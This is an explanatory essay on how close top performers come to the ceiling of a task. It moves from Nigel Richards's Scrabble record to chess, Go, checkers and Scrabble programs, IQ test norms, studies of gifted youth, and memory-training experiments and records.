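French-speaking players also compete at duplicate Scrabble, in which everyone has the same tiles and board. On each turn, all the players write down a play within a time limit, and the highest-scoring play then goes on every board. Players' results depend on how many points they lose by missing these plays. Duplicate removes the opponent and the luck of the draw, so it mainly tests word knowledge and the ability to search a board quickly.

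At the world championships, players have two minutes a turn in the seven-game main event and one minute in the blitz. Richards lost eight points in the main event in 2015 and finished second by one point. In 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2025 he won both events without losing a point. The Fédération Française de Scrabble credits him with a run of fifty perfect games across the two events.

Earlier champions had not come close to this. *Montreux 2011* (Chincholle, 2011) reports that the defending champion, Antonin Michel, played only one perfect game when Desjardins won the 2011 title. Franck Maniquant, who now edits the French federation's magazine, lost only three points in the opening blitz game in 2015 and hoped he had won it. When a friend told him that Richards had played it perfectly, Maniquant replied that this was impossible.

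Hervé Bohbot, who has won four world pairs titles with Richards, says Richards finds the best play in about 15 seconds, however difficult it is, and then needs almost as long to write it down. Many of the errors Richards still makes are slips of the pen. In 2025, for example, he wrote CASFIAS instead of FASCIAS, and Bohbot corrected it.

The best other players are not far behind on this measure. Desjardins came second in the main event in 2025, losing eight points on two missed plays in seven games. He has also twice had a perfect score in a five-game Quebec championship, although players there have three minutes a turn. Richards has reached the task ceiling in duplicate.

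### One play in Bangalore

Richards's best-known play came in January 2024, when he was leading Rajiv Antao by 583 points to 237. He held the letters A, C, E, N, O, R and T, which spell ENACTOR, worth 70 points. Using a letter already on the board, he could have played COPARENT for 82, SORTANCE for 83 or SARCONET for 89.

Richards found a play worth 92 points. The P of ERUPTION was in the same column as TED, with seven empty squares between them. He filled the gap with E, R, N, O, C, T and A to make PERNOCTATED, which means "spent the night in prayer or keeping watch". The A also turned NON into ANON.

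To find the play, Richards had to consider joining two distant groups of letters, know an 11-letter word that most experts have never studied, and check the word it formed at the side. Seven different tiles can fill a gap of seven squares in 5,040 orders. He told another player finding the play took him about 20 seconds. Sokol said he could solve the anagram a hundred times and never see where it fit on the board.

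Yet the word gained him only three points over SARCONET, in a game he had already won. After the tournament, an expert had the program Macondo play 10 million games against itself. It made an 11-letter bingo once in every 6,646 games per player. At that rate, someone who knew every word would expect to make fewer than one such bingo in 4,000 games. So learning words of this length does little to explain why Richards wins, but the play shows how thoroughly he searches the board.

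### Memory and study

Richards rarely gives interviews, so most accounts of how he learns words come from other people. In 1999 he told Fatsis that he had read two books of word lists and the 1,953-page Chambers Dictionary, and could later picture the pages, which he went over in his mind while cycling. He said he could recall a word only if he had seen it, not if he had just heard it. In 2011 he told Cecilia Le, an American player, that he had memorised every word of up to 15 letters and studied for an hour a day, in alphabetical order.

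The rest is hearsay, though from people who know him. Howard Warner, a New Zealand player, says Richards typed the dictionary into a spreadsheet when he started, and would see a word's row and column before the word itself. Gerry Carter, who has known him since the 1990s, says Richards has to keep studying to retain the words, which suggests that his memory fades without practice, as other people's does. Bohbot never asked Richards how long he took to relearn the French list for 2025, after two new editions, but guesses it was less than a month.

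The perfect duplicate games are better evidence than any of these stories, because missing one high-scoring word would have made a game imperfect. They do not prove that he knows every word, since most words never came up. He has also made mistakes, such as playing the invalid word REVOTAE in 2016.

Practice alone does not seem to account for his lead. *Winning SCRABBLE and the Nature of Expertise*, an article by the psychologist David Hambrick in Scientific American, describes a study in which elite players had spent an average of more than 5,000 hours studying the game, and average competitors about 1,300. At an hour a day, 5,000 hours would take almost 14 years. Richards won his national championship about two years after he started, although he may have studied more than an hour a day at first.

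### What one outlier can show

Richards has won 76 per cent of his games, and the next four players on the list have won 68, 67, 66 and 66 per cent. If he had never taken up Scrabble, someone trying to guess the best possible record from those four figures would probably have said about 70. The highest level anyone has reached can therefore be well above what everyone else's results would suggest, and the records can't show whether an even better player never took up the game.

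Chance could still account for a lead like this. Near the top of a bell curve, the gap between first and second is on average about twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. Judging by the other four players, Richards should lead by about 1.7 percentage points, but he leads by 8. Four players are too few to estimate the expected lead precisely. Allowing for that uncertainty, a lead at least this large would arise about one time in eighteen. People also chose Richards as an example because of his lead. Among dozens of games and sports, a few should have a champion this far ahead even if talent follows a bell curve in all of them. Marion Tinsley, who lost three games of checkers in more than 40 years of tournaments, may be another such champion.

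As in sprinting and tennis, a lead over rivals does not show how far away a limit is, or whether there is one. In duplicate Scrabble and in the endgame, Richards plays at or very near the maximum the rules allow. In the full game, it is probably possible to play better than he does, but nobody knows how much better a human could play.

Richards's record also does not show how far general intelligence can go. Hambrick describes research by Michael Toma and colleagues in which elite Scrabble players did better than students at a highly selective university on tests of working memory and visuospatial reasoning. Scrabble therefore draws on abilities that are useful elsewhere, but winning takes a particular combination of them, and practising the game is unlikely to make anyone more intelligent in general. Richards can win in French even though he cannot hold a conversation in it. A Scrabble record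 cannot support Eldar's claim, made to Defector, that Richards's brain goes far beyond that of any chess champion.

### Could anyone match him?

Several of Richards's strongest rivals think nobody could match him. Desjardins compares playing him to being five feet tall and playing basketball against someone eight feet tall, and believes no current player would reach his level even with unlimited time to train. Eldar goes further and says no amount of practice or innate talent would let any normal person rival him. Some very dedicated people have tried. Fatsis (2026), in *Heartbreak, Triumph, Genius*, describes Mack Meller, who has played since childhood, as having the most complete word knowledge of anyone except Richards. Meller has won 70 per cent of his games.

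The main reply is that few people have ever tried. The international French-language federation has just over 20,000 licensed players, according to allAfrica's *Scrabble francophone* (2026). The top prize in Bangkok was $10,000, and Carter thinks Richards is the only person who has ever made a living from tournaments. If 20,000 players were a random sample of humanity, the best of them should be about 4 SD above average in talent for the game, and more than 200,000 living people would be more talented. Even if Richards is 5 SD above average, a bell curve would put about 2,300 living people above him.

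Those numbers are probably too high, because people with exceptional memories are more likely than others to take up Scrabble and keep playing. But Richards started playing at 28, and only because his mother wanted a game she might win. Desjardins's claim about current competitors is plausible. But Eldar's claim covers everyone, including billions of people who have never studied a word list, and we can infer very little about them from tournament results.

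## How far game programs have gone beyond the best players

Tournament results show how far Nigel Richards is ahead of other people, but not how much better than him it is possible to play. A program that regularly beats the best people at a game helps answer this, because it shows that the task ceiling is above them by at least the program's lead. People may not be able to close that gap, though, because the program may win through calculations that no brain could carry out.

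### Turning wins into rating points

The Elo system converts results into a rating gap. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If a player scores a share s of the points against an opponent, the gap between them is

−400 × log₁₀(1/s − 1)

For someone who scores 75 per cent, 1/s − 1 is one third, its logarithm is −0.477, and the gap is 191 points.

| Score against the opponent | Rating gap |
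|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 53% | 21 |
| 62% | 85 |
| 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 382 |
| 99% | 798 |

Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The system also assumes that gaps add up, so if A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A should score 76 per cent against C. This makes it possible to compare players who have never met, although real results do not always fit the rule.

Short matches give only a rough estimate of the Elo rating gap between two players. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a study of chess programs written by AI agents, gives the standard error as about 400/(ln 10 × √(N s(1 − s))), where N is the number of games and s is the fraction of available points scored. After 100 games between equal players, the 95 per cent margin is about plus or minus 70 points. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 4,600 games.

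### BestBot

The strongest Scrabble program is probably BestBot, which plays on Woogles, a website for Scrabble-like games. Woogles' *The Mathematics and Algorithms behind BestBot* explains how the program chooses its moves. For most of the game, BestBot uses simulation. It takes a promising play, deals the opponent random tiles from those not yet seen, and plays on for at least five turns. It then estimates the chance of winning from the score and the number of tiles left in the bag, based on millions of games it played against itself. It repeats this process thousands of times with different tiles, using a statistical test to drop plays that have fallen too far behind and leave more time for the others.

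The letters a player keeps also matter, because some combinations are much more likely to make a bingo on the next turn. BestBot has a value for every possible set of one to six leftover letters, calculated from hundreds of millions of fast games.

BestBot switches from simulation to exact calculation when one tile or none is left in the bag. Once the bag is empty, it is certain to find the best play if it finishes calculating within three minutes. It usually does, and when it doesn't, its play is rarely more than a point or two worse than the best.

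BestBot's methods won 56 to 57 per cent of games against settings equivalent to those of Quackle, the program that made four times as many endgame errors as Richards. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 42 to 49 rating points. In a long series on YouTube, Mack Meller, the 2024 North American champion, has won 40 to 42 per cent of his games against BestBot, which puts him 56 to 70 points below it.

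Richards may be about as good as BestBot. He has won 76 per cent of his tournament games and Meller 70 per cent, so if they faced similar opponents, Richards is 53 rating points above Meller. BestBot is about 63 points above Meller, so it would be 10 points above Richards. The margin of error is large, because the uncertainty in Meller's result over 100 games is alone about 70 points. But Woogles similarly estimates that the best programs win close to half their games against the best people. *Bayesian Rack Inference in Macondo*, a later post by BestBot's developer, suggests that perhaps five people or fewer could beat BestBot over 100 games.

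### What the opponent's tiles are worth

At the 2018 North American championship in Buffalo, Joel Sherman began a game against Richards by exchanging two Us. Richards held A, E, L, N, O, Q and T, and the commentators expected him to play QAT for 24 points. He exchanged the O and the Q instead. Someone who exchanges only two tiles has probably kept five good ones, and QAT would have given Sherman useful letters to build on. Sherman had in fact kept A, E, N, S and T, one of the best sets in the game.

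Macondo, the software behind BestBot, prefers QAT if it treats Sherman's tiles as random. When it takes the exchange into account, it slightly prefers Richards's move, with a 43.3 per cent chance of winning against 43.1. (Sherman won anyway, and took the title.)

The developer then tested how much this kind of deduction could help. A new version of the program worked out which tiles the opponent had probably kept by finding the racks that would have made their last play a good one. Other versions could see some or all of the opponent's tiles. Each main test used more than 10,000 games.

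| Advantage | Games won | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deducing which tiles the opponent kept | 51.9% | 13 |
| Seeing the tiles the opponent kept | 53.3% | 23 |
| Playing first | 56–57% | 42–49 |
| Seeing the opponent's whole rack | About 62% | 85 |

Many players had expected seeing an opponent's tiles to help far more. When the developer asked in a Scrabble forum whether people would rather play first or see the tiles their opponent had kept, most chose the tiles. Some thought the result must be a mistake until John O'Laughlin, who works on Quackle, repeated the experiment independently. Seeing the tiles helps less than players expected because both sides keep drawing new ones, so most of what someone learns on the first turn is out of date by the third.

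The 62 per cent figure comes from a brief test, and a program that judged positions better might gain more from the information. The deduction method gave a clear gain at only one of the six settings tried. Still, no fair player can know the whole rack, so perfect deduction about the opponent's tiles should add no more than about 85 points to a program that otherwise plays like BestBot.

### How luck hides skill in Scrabble

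When luck strongly affects the score, a much more skilled player can win only slightly more often. Thomas (2018), in *Variance Decomposition and Replication In Scrabble*, had two copies of the program Quackle play 4.94 million games, using each of 49,400 tile orders 100 times. Since the players were equally good, any difference in their scores was due to luck or to who went first. The order of the tiles explained half of the variation in the winning margin. The rest came from how the board developed after small random changes in the choice of moves. Playing first was worth about 14 points, while the margin had a standard deviation of about 100 points.

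If luck adds a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 100 points to every game, Richards, whose average lead is 72 points, should win 76 per cent of his games, and he has. David Eldar, whose average lead is 49 points, should win 69 per cent, and he has won 68. On the same curve, winning 90 per cent of games would require an average lead of 128 points. Winning 99 per cent would require a lead of 233, which is more than half of the 435 points that the first player scored on average in the simulations.

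Endgame skill makes little difference on this scale. Richards's error rate was about a fortieth of his top-ten opponents', but their mistakes lost them only about six points a game, which would change the share of games won by about two percentage points. Woogles regards a set of leftover-letter values that won 50.3 per cent of games as a fairly significant improvement.

Luck also misleads spectators. During Meller's series, many viewers said the program must be rigging the draw. The code that deals the tiles is public, and Woogles points out that this code has no information about which player is drawing.

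### A thousand points above Carlsen

Chess has no hidden or randomly drawn tiles, and its programs are much further ahead of the best players. In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen led the human list with 2,804, his lowest rating since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3,792 in May on the blitz list published by CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs. If both numbers were on the same scale, Carlsen could expect to draw about one game in 150 and lose the rest.

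Ratings for people and programs are not on quite the same scale. *Giraffe* (2015) explains that ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, and people and programs had played too few official games against each other to connect their pools. Even among programs, the pool and the type of game make a large difference. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and 3,829 in Chess324, which shuffles fewer of them. The lead over Carlsen could easily be a few hundred points larger or smaller than the lists suggest.

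Comparing thinking times measures the gap without relying on rating pools. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would be level with the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds for a game in which the champion has two hours. According to the developers, version 17 needed at most a sixth of version 14's time to analyse a game equally well, so the figure today may be about one second. These are the developers' own estimates, but a large gap is not in dispute.

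### Why engine ratings may level off

Ratings show no obvious slowdown so far. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes an almost straight-line rise in the best programs' ratings, from about 1,500 in the mid-1960s to 3,200 in 2011. That is 37 points a year. The May 2026 rating of 3,792 would mean a rise of 39 points a year since 2011, if the two scales matched. This is hard to reconcile with Howey's claim that progress slowed above 3,500, though the scales are uncertain enough to hide a modest slowdown.

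Draws should eventually hold the ratings down. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* records 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other strong programs. Stockfish won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705. Its score of 64 per cent amounts to a lead of 100 rating points. Excluding draws, it won 87 per cent of the games, which would be a lead of 327 points. Some testers prefer ratings without draws for this reason, according to Schröder's *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* Others start the games from lopsided openings, where a small advantage in skill is more likely to decide the result.

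Recent Stockfish releases give mixed evidence about whether playing strength has a ceiling. The developers run games in pairs, so that each version plays both sides of the same opening.

| Version | Maximum rating gain over the previous version | Pairs won for each pair lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | 50 | Up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | 46 | Up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 18 | 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | 44 | More than 3 |

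The rating gains have barely shrunk, but the new version's wins have become less one-sided. That could be an early sign of a ceiling, or it could reflect changes in the openings or test conditions.

Nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play, because chess has not been solved. Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 sensible games of chess. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that computers have worked out the correct result only for positions with a few pieces left, and that they store these results in tables called tablebases. For most other positions, the calculation is too large to carry out.

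If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, a perfect player's rating may not be far above that of a very good program. Suppose a program draws half its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. The perfect player scores 75 per cent, which corresponds to a rating lead of 191 points. If the program draws nine games in ten, the lead falls to 35 points. The January version of Stockfish was not perfect, since it lost 5 per cent of its games to weaker programs, although some of those games may have started from lost positions.

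### Perfect play in checkers and nine men's morris

In solved games, people can play against a perfect program. Marion Tinsley came close to perfect play in checkers. In 1992 he played a match against Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer's team, and won four games, lost two and drew 33. Chinook was not yet perfect, and the team did not solve checkers until 2007. But a player who drew nine games in ten against a perfect program and lost the rest would be only 35 Elo points below it, however much more the program could calculate. Tinsley may have been about that close to the task ceiling.

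Nine men's morris is a simpler game. Each player places nine pieces on a board of 24 points, then slides them along the lines, and removes an enemy piece after getting three in a row. Perfect play leads to a draw. In *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris*, Gévay and Danner (2014) worked backwards from finished games through 27 billion positions to build a program that can look up the correct result of every position.

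At first the program won only 11 of 47 games against players who held the title of "master" on a website. It never gave away a draw, but it treated all draws as equal and did not set problems for its opponents. Gévay and Danner then changed it to prefer draws that lead towards positions where the opponent can easily go wrong, such as endings with six pieces against three. The new version won 18 of 36 games against masters, and 6 of 19 against the strongest player on the site.

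A perfect program cannot lose from a drawn position, so the other games must have been draws. On that basis, the first version was 83 points better than the masters and the second was 191 better. Both versions played perfectly, meaning that neither ever made a move that worsened the result. A perfect player therefore has no single rating, because its lead depends on how well it exploits its opponents' weaknesses.

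The lead also shrinks as opponents improve. The improved version won 57 per cent of its games against an ordinary search program that examined 100,000 to 200,000 positions per move. When the opponent examined 800,000 to 1.6 million, the improved version won 25 per cent. If chess programs approach perfect play, the gaps between their ratings should shrink too.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers the best evidence that a long plateau in human performance can end. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and strong programs became widely available the next year. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined what happened to professional play.

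The researchers collected 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, the program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo preferred. The difference, in percentage points, measured how much worse the player's move was. Because the comparison followed the same players over time, a change in who was playing could not explain the results.

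The quality of the moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The loss from the first move that made a game different from all earlier ones fell by about 1.1 percentage points, and the loss from the other moves fell by about 0.6 points per move. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains add up, a professional now loses about 18 percentage points less in the opening than before.

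Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved only by memorising the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of all human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 per cent improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's recommendation, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. Memorisation probably accounts for some of the improvement, but not all of it.

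The study cannot prove that the programs caused the change, because they reached every professional at the same time, which left no comparison group. But the timing is hard to explain otherwise. Whatever the cause, professionals in 2015 were well below the possible maximum for the opening, and nobody could have known this from 66 years of flat results. Professionals had learned mainly from one another during those decades, so they could all share the same mistakes.

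### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Chess players have used strong programs for decades, and the top rating has not risen. Carlsen was at 2,853 in September 2015 and is at 2,804 now. Players may still have improved, because ratings, like IQ scores, stay the same if everyone improves together.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested directly whether the best chess players could still learn from a program, AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, without human games. The researchers looked for patterns in the activity of its neural network that distinguished the plans it followed from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that another program could learn from examples and that contained something absent from human games. They turned each pattern into a set of puzzles, with AlphaZero's choice as the correct answer.

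Four grandmasters took part, one rated between 2,600 and 2,700 and three between 2,700 and 2,800. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position so much that White could later give up the queen for two minor pieces and still stand better. The grandmaster missed the idea but understood it at once when shown the moves.

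The experiment was small. The percentages work out to about 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. No control group solved both sets without the lesson, so the second set may have been easier. Some players considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it, which suggests that people can keep old habits after a lesson. Even so, the results suggest that AlphaZero's lead came partly from ideas that people can learn. Nobody has tested how much of its lead would remain if players learned all those ideas.

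### Forty years from amateur to champion

Programs have usually taken decades to get from beginner to champion. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 40 years to rise from a rating of 1,300 to 2,800, and that Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and in 1994 Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player in history.

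Progress can seem sudden as programs near the level of the best players. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* reports that in 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. But programs had been improving fairly steadily since 1997, at levels of play that few people outside the game noticed.

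Human brains are so alike that it is puzzling why programs take so long to cross the range of human ability. Slate Star Codex considers several explanations. Harmful mutations may make many brains work less well than their design allows, just as removing a random part usually makes a machine worse. Or chess may use general abilities so inefficiently that a beginner applies only a small part of the brain's power to it, while an expert applies much more. A program may also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average performance stays within the human range for years.

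Chess programs improved at about the same speed after reaching Carlsen's level as before. If he were close to the task ceiling in chess, they should have slowed down there. Their nominal rating lead over him is now about half the gap between a beginner rated 800 and a champion rated 2,800.

The gap between the best players and programs varies by game. People with similar brains and dedication have ended up about 1,000 rating points behind the programs in chess, roughly level with them in Scrabble, and perhaps only a few dozen points from perfection in checkers. Much of the difference comes from the games themselves. Chess rewards deeper calculation at almost every move, luck in drawing tiles keeps even a much better Scrabble player from winning every time, and a careful checkers player can usually hold a draw. A small gap between champions and programs may therefore show only that the game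 leaves little room for a larger one.

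## Ability tests and training experiments

A chess or Scrabble rating measures skill at one game. Psychologists design IQ tests to measure reasoning more broadly, but because of how they calculate the scores, no IQ record could show whether human ability has a limit. Better evidence comes from what high scorers go on to achieve and from experiments in which people practise a mental task for months or years.

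### How test makers turn answers into an IQ

The first IQs were ratios. Testers divided a child's mental age, the age at which a typical child does equally well, by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who did as well as a typical nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. The method does not work for adults, since a clever 30-year-old does not perform like a typical 45-year-old.

Modern tests instead rank each person against a sample of people the same age and convert the rank to a position on the bell curve. Because only rank counts, someone who answers ten more questions than the next person gets the same score as if they had answered one more.

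Ratio scores and ranked scores are distributed differently at the top. Ruf (2003), in *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, explains that Form L-M, an old version of the Stanford-Binet test that used ratios, gave far more very high scores than a bell curve predicts. Ranked scores cannot do that in the sample used to set them, because the publisher decides in advance how rare each score will be. Neither distribution shows how intelligence itself is distributed. According to Ruf, the famous claim that Einstein had an IQ near 200 presumably refers to a ratio, and even Einstein might have struggled to score 200 on a modern test.

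### Scores above 160

The fifth edition of the Wechsler test for children was standardized on a sample of 2,200, about 200 for each year of age from 6 to 16. A sample that size will include very few children with extreme scores.

| IQ | Share of people at or above it, on a bell curve | Expected number among 2,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 50 |
| 145 | 1 in 741 | 3 |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.07 |
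| 180 | 1 in 20 million | 0.0001 |
| 210 | 1 in 9 trillion | practically 0 |

The publisher nevertheless issued tables in 2019 that run up to 210. In *Extended Norms*, Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019) report that they kept the scores consistent with the bell curve and checked them on 108 highly gifted children sent in by psychologists. The new tables raised the group's average full-scale IQ from 134.9 to 136.3 and its highest from 156 to 162. Nobody in the group came near 210, so the top of the scale is an extrapolation.

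One of the 108 scored 180 on the verbal part of the test. If scores followed a bell curve, only about two American children aged 6 to 16 would score that high. It seems more likely that the extended tables give such scores too easily than that the psychologists had found one of those two children.

Tests also run out of hard questions. In one part of the Wechsler test, children explain how two things are alike and can earn at most 46 points. A child who has just turned six and earns all 46 gets a scaled score of 28, which is 6 SD above average. A child who is almost eleven gets 23 for the same 46 points, because more children that age come close to a perfect score. The test can't show how much better the older child could have done with harder questions.

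The highest IQ on record therefore depends heavily on the publisher's tables. Ruf puts the usual upper limit of ranked scores at 150 to 160, while the Stanford-Binet's extended scale goes up to 225. If the record stayed at 160 for decades and then jumped, a new table could be the cause.

### Differences within the top 1 per cent

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving able children a test meant for much older ones and tracking what they later achieve. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has done this since 1971, when Julian Stanley started it at Johns Hopkins University. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) describe a plan to follow more than 6,000 people, in five groups, for 50 years. Most entered at 12 or 13, after scoring in the top few per cent on ordinary school tests. They then took the SAT, an exam for university applicants, which has enough hard questions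 to separate children who would all get top marks on a test for their own age.

Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, followed 1,586 of the participants, all of whom had been in the top 1 per cent, for more than 25 years. Those with higher maths scores by age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. This was true within each group of people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, so better access to advanced degrees cannot fully explain the difference. Other analyses of the study compared the top and bottom quarters of the top 1 per cent and found that the top quarter also did better on doctorates, income and tenure at leading universities.

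The most able group in the study were about the top one in 10,000 in ability. By age 38, 44 per cent of them had doctorates, including degrees in medicine and law, according to Vanderbilt University (2014), where the study is now based. About 3 per cent of American adults have such a degree. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) reports a similar result from a separate talent search at Duke University, in which 37 per cent of 259 equally able children had doctorates by age 40, and 9 per cent had patents.

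These comparisons use only the order of the children's scores, so they do not depend on the bell curve. Whether the returns to ability shrink near the top is harder to determine, because stretching or compressing the scale changes the answer. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) argue in *Intellectual Precocity* that more than a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1 per cent. That share also depends on the scale and on the number of people included. On a bell curve, the top 1 per cent would take up 32 per cent of the range among eight billion people, but only 17 per cent among 2,200.

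The study shows that achievement keeps rising with ability as far up as the researchers could measure. It cannot show that ability has no limit, because running speed has a limit and faster runners still win more races all the way up to it. About 800,000 living people should be at or above the one-in-10,000 level, which is 3.7 standard deviations (SD) above average, while the most able of the eight billion people alive should be 6.4 SD above. The study provides almost no evidence about people that far above average, and even less about people more able than anyone alive. High scorers may also have achieved more because they received more encouragement, although that would hardly explain differences decades later among people with the same degree.

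### Does ability stop mattering at 120?

In *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) reject the view, held by many people, that extra intelligence stops helping above a certain level. Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, describes the usual version, which puts that level at an IQ of 120. Nearly all the children in the precocity study were above 120, and those with higher scores still tended to do better. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues add that a person's career is also affected by the balance between their mathematical, verbal and spatial abilities, their interests and how they want to live.

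*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* is a broader test, combining four studies that followed 48,558 people of all abilities in the United States and Britain, beginning in 1957. The researchers fitted both straight lines and curves to the relation between ability in youth and later education, work, health and social life. Most of the relations were close to straight or close to zero, and any curvature was nearly always too small to matter. Ability explained at most about a quarter of the differences in any outcome. In a group this size, about 4,400 people should have an IQ above 120, which is plenty for testing the threshold. Only about 65 should be above 145, so the evidence is much weaker at the extreme top.

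Swedish earnings data seem to support the opposite conclusion. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then stayed about 1 standard deviation above the population average. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

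But this study measures how able the highest earners are, whereas the threshold claim is about how well the most able people do. If pay depends on ability, family background and luck, and luck varies most at the top, then the highest earners will mostly be lucky people of fairly high ability, even though more ability would still have raised anyone's pay. The plateau may also be particular to the Swedish data. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports that in other data the relation becomes steeper near the top, both for earnings at each level of ability and for ability at each level of earnings.

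### From 7 digits to 82

Training experiments can show whether a person's apparent limit is real. In May 1978 the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson began testing how many random digits a student, Steve Faloon, could repeat in order after hearing them at one per second. The next list was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. Faloon started at seven, which is average. Chase and Ericsson (1979) report that he reached 38 after six months and 70 after 18 months, with about 200 hours of practice. Chase and Ericsson's *Skill and Working Memory* (1982) reports that his best over two years was 82. The most anyone had repeated in earlier research was around 20.

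Faloon was a good distance runner, and on the fifth day he began turning groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates for digits that did not make a plausible time, remembering 893 as a very old man, aged 89.3, and 1946 as the year after the Second World War.

With these associations alone, he should have stopped at 28 digits, if he could hold seven items and each was a group of four digits. He also learned to file the groups in a fixed structure, like folders within folders, and decided before each list how he would divide it up. His progress stalled twice, first at around 18 digits, when he had too many groups to keep in order. Both times he started improving again by adding another level to the structure. After about 50 digits, he kept improving without any major change of method,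 apparently because he was retrieving the associations faster.

Two other people took part. Dario Donatelli, also a runner, learned Faloon's system from the researchers and reached 68 digits. The other, a woman, invented her own system based on dates and times of day but never developed a filing structure. She got no further than about 18 digits and eventually gave up. Someone who had tested only her might have concluded that 18 was close to the human limit.

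When the researchers switched Faloon from digits to consonants after three months of practice, his span fell back to about six. He had memorized digits by associating them with things like running times, which he could not do with consonants. He had not enlarged his short-term memory, which Chase and Ericsson think holds only three or four groups however much a person practises. Similarly, chess masters can recall a real position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds, but do poorly when the pieces are placed at random.

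So Faloon's short-term memory may well have been at or near a limit while his performance rose more than tenfold. Chase and Ericsson concluded that, with the right system, there is "seemingly no limit" to such improvement. Two years of one man's progress can't establish that improvement is unlimited, but it shows that a limit on one part of the mind doesn't necessarily determine how much a person can do with it.

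### Memory records and sprint records

Competitors in memory competitions have since taken the same methods much further. They turn digits or playing cards into images they have learned in advance, then imagine placing those images in order along a familiar route.

| Event | Earlier mark | Later mark | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 2 minutes (1993) | 12.74 s (2018) | 9.4 times as fast |
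| Digits heard at one per second | 82 (Faloon, by 1980) | 660 (2024) | 8 times as many |
| Men's 100 metres | 9.95 s (1968) | 9.58 s (2009) | 4% faster |
| Men's long jump | 8.90 m (1968) | 8.95 m (1991) | 0.6% further |

*An introduction to memory competitions, records and techniques* (Wiederhold, 2025) gives the card times, and Sizzltek Wiki's *World Memory Championships* gives the 660 digits recalled by Hu Xueyan of China. The comparison with Faloon is rough, because competitors score every digit up to their first mistake, while Faloon had to get the whole list right. The rival memory federation's record is lower, at 456 digits.

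Much of this difference between memory and athletics comes from how new memory competitions are. They began in 1991, by which time people had been racing seriously for a century. Wiederhold names three world champions who won within two years of starting to compete, which would be almost unthinkable in sprinting or chess. He expects at least some records to keep improving. Such fast progress suggests that few people have tried and that good methods are still spreading, so it is only weak evidence that memory has a higher limit than athletic performance.

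The card record may be starting to level off. Art of Memory's *Card Memorization Events* still lists the 12.74 seconds set eight years ago. Alex Mullen has managed 11.89 seconds in an online format, where competitors press a key instead of turning cards over. Both federations hold their 2026 world championships later in December.

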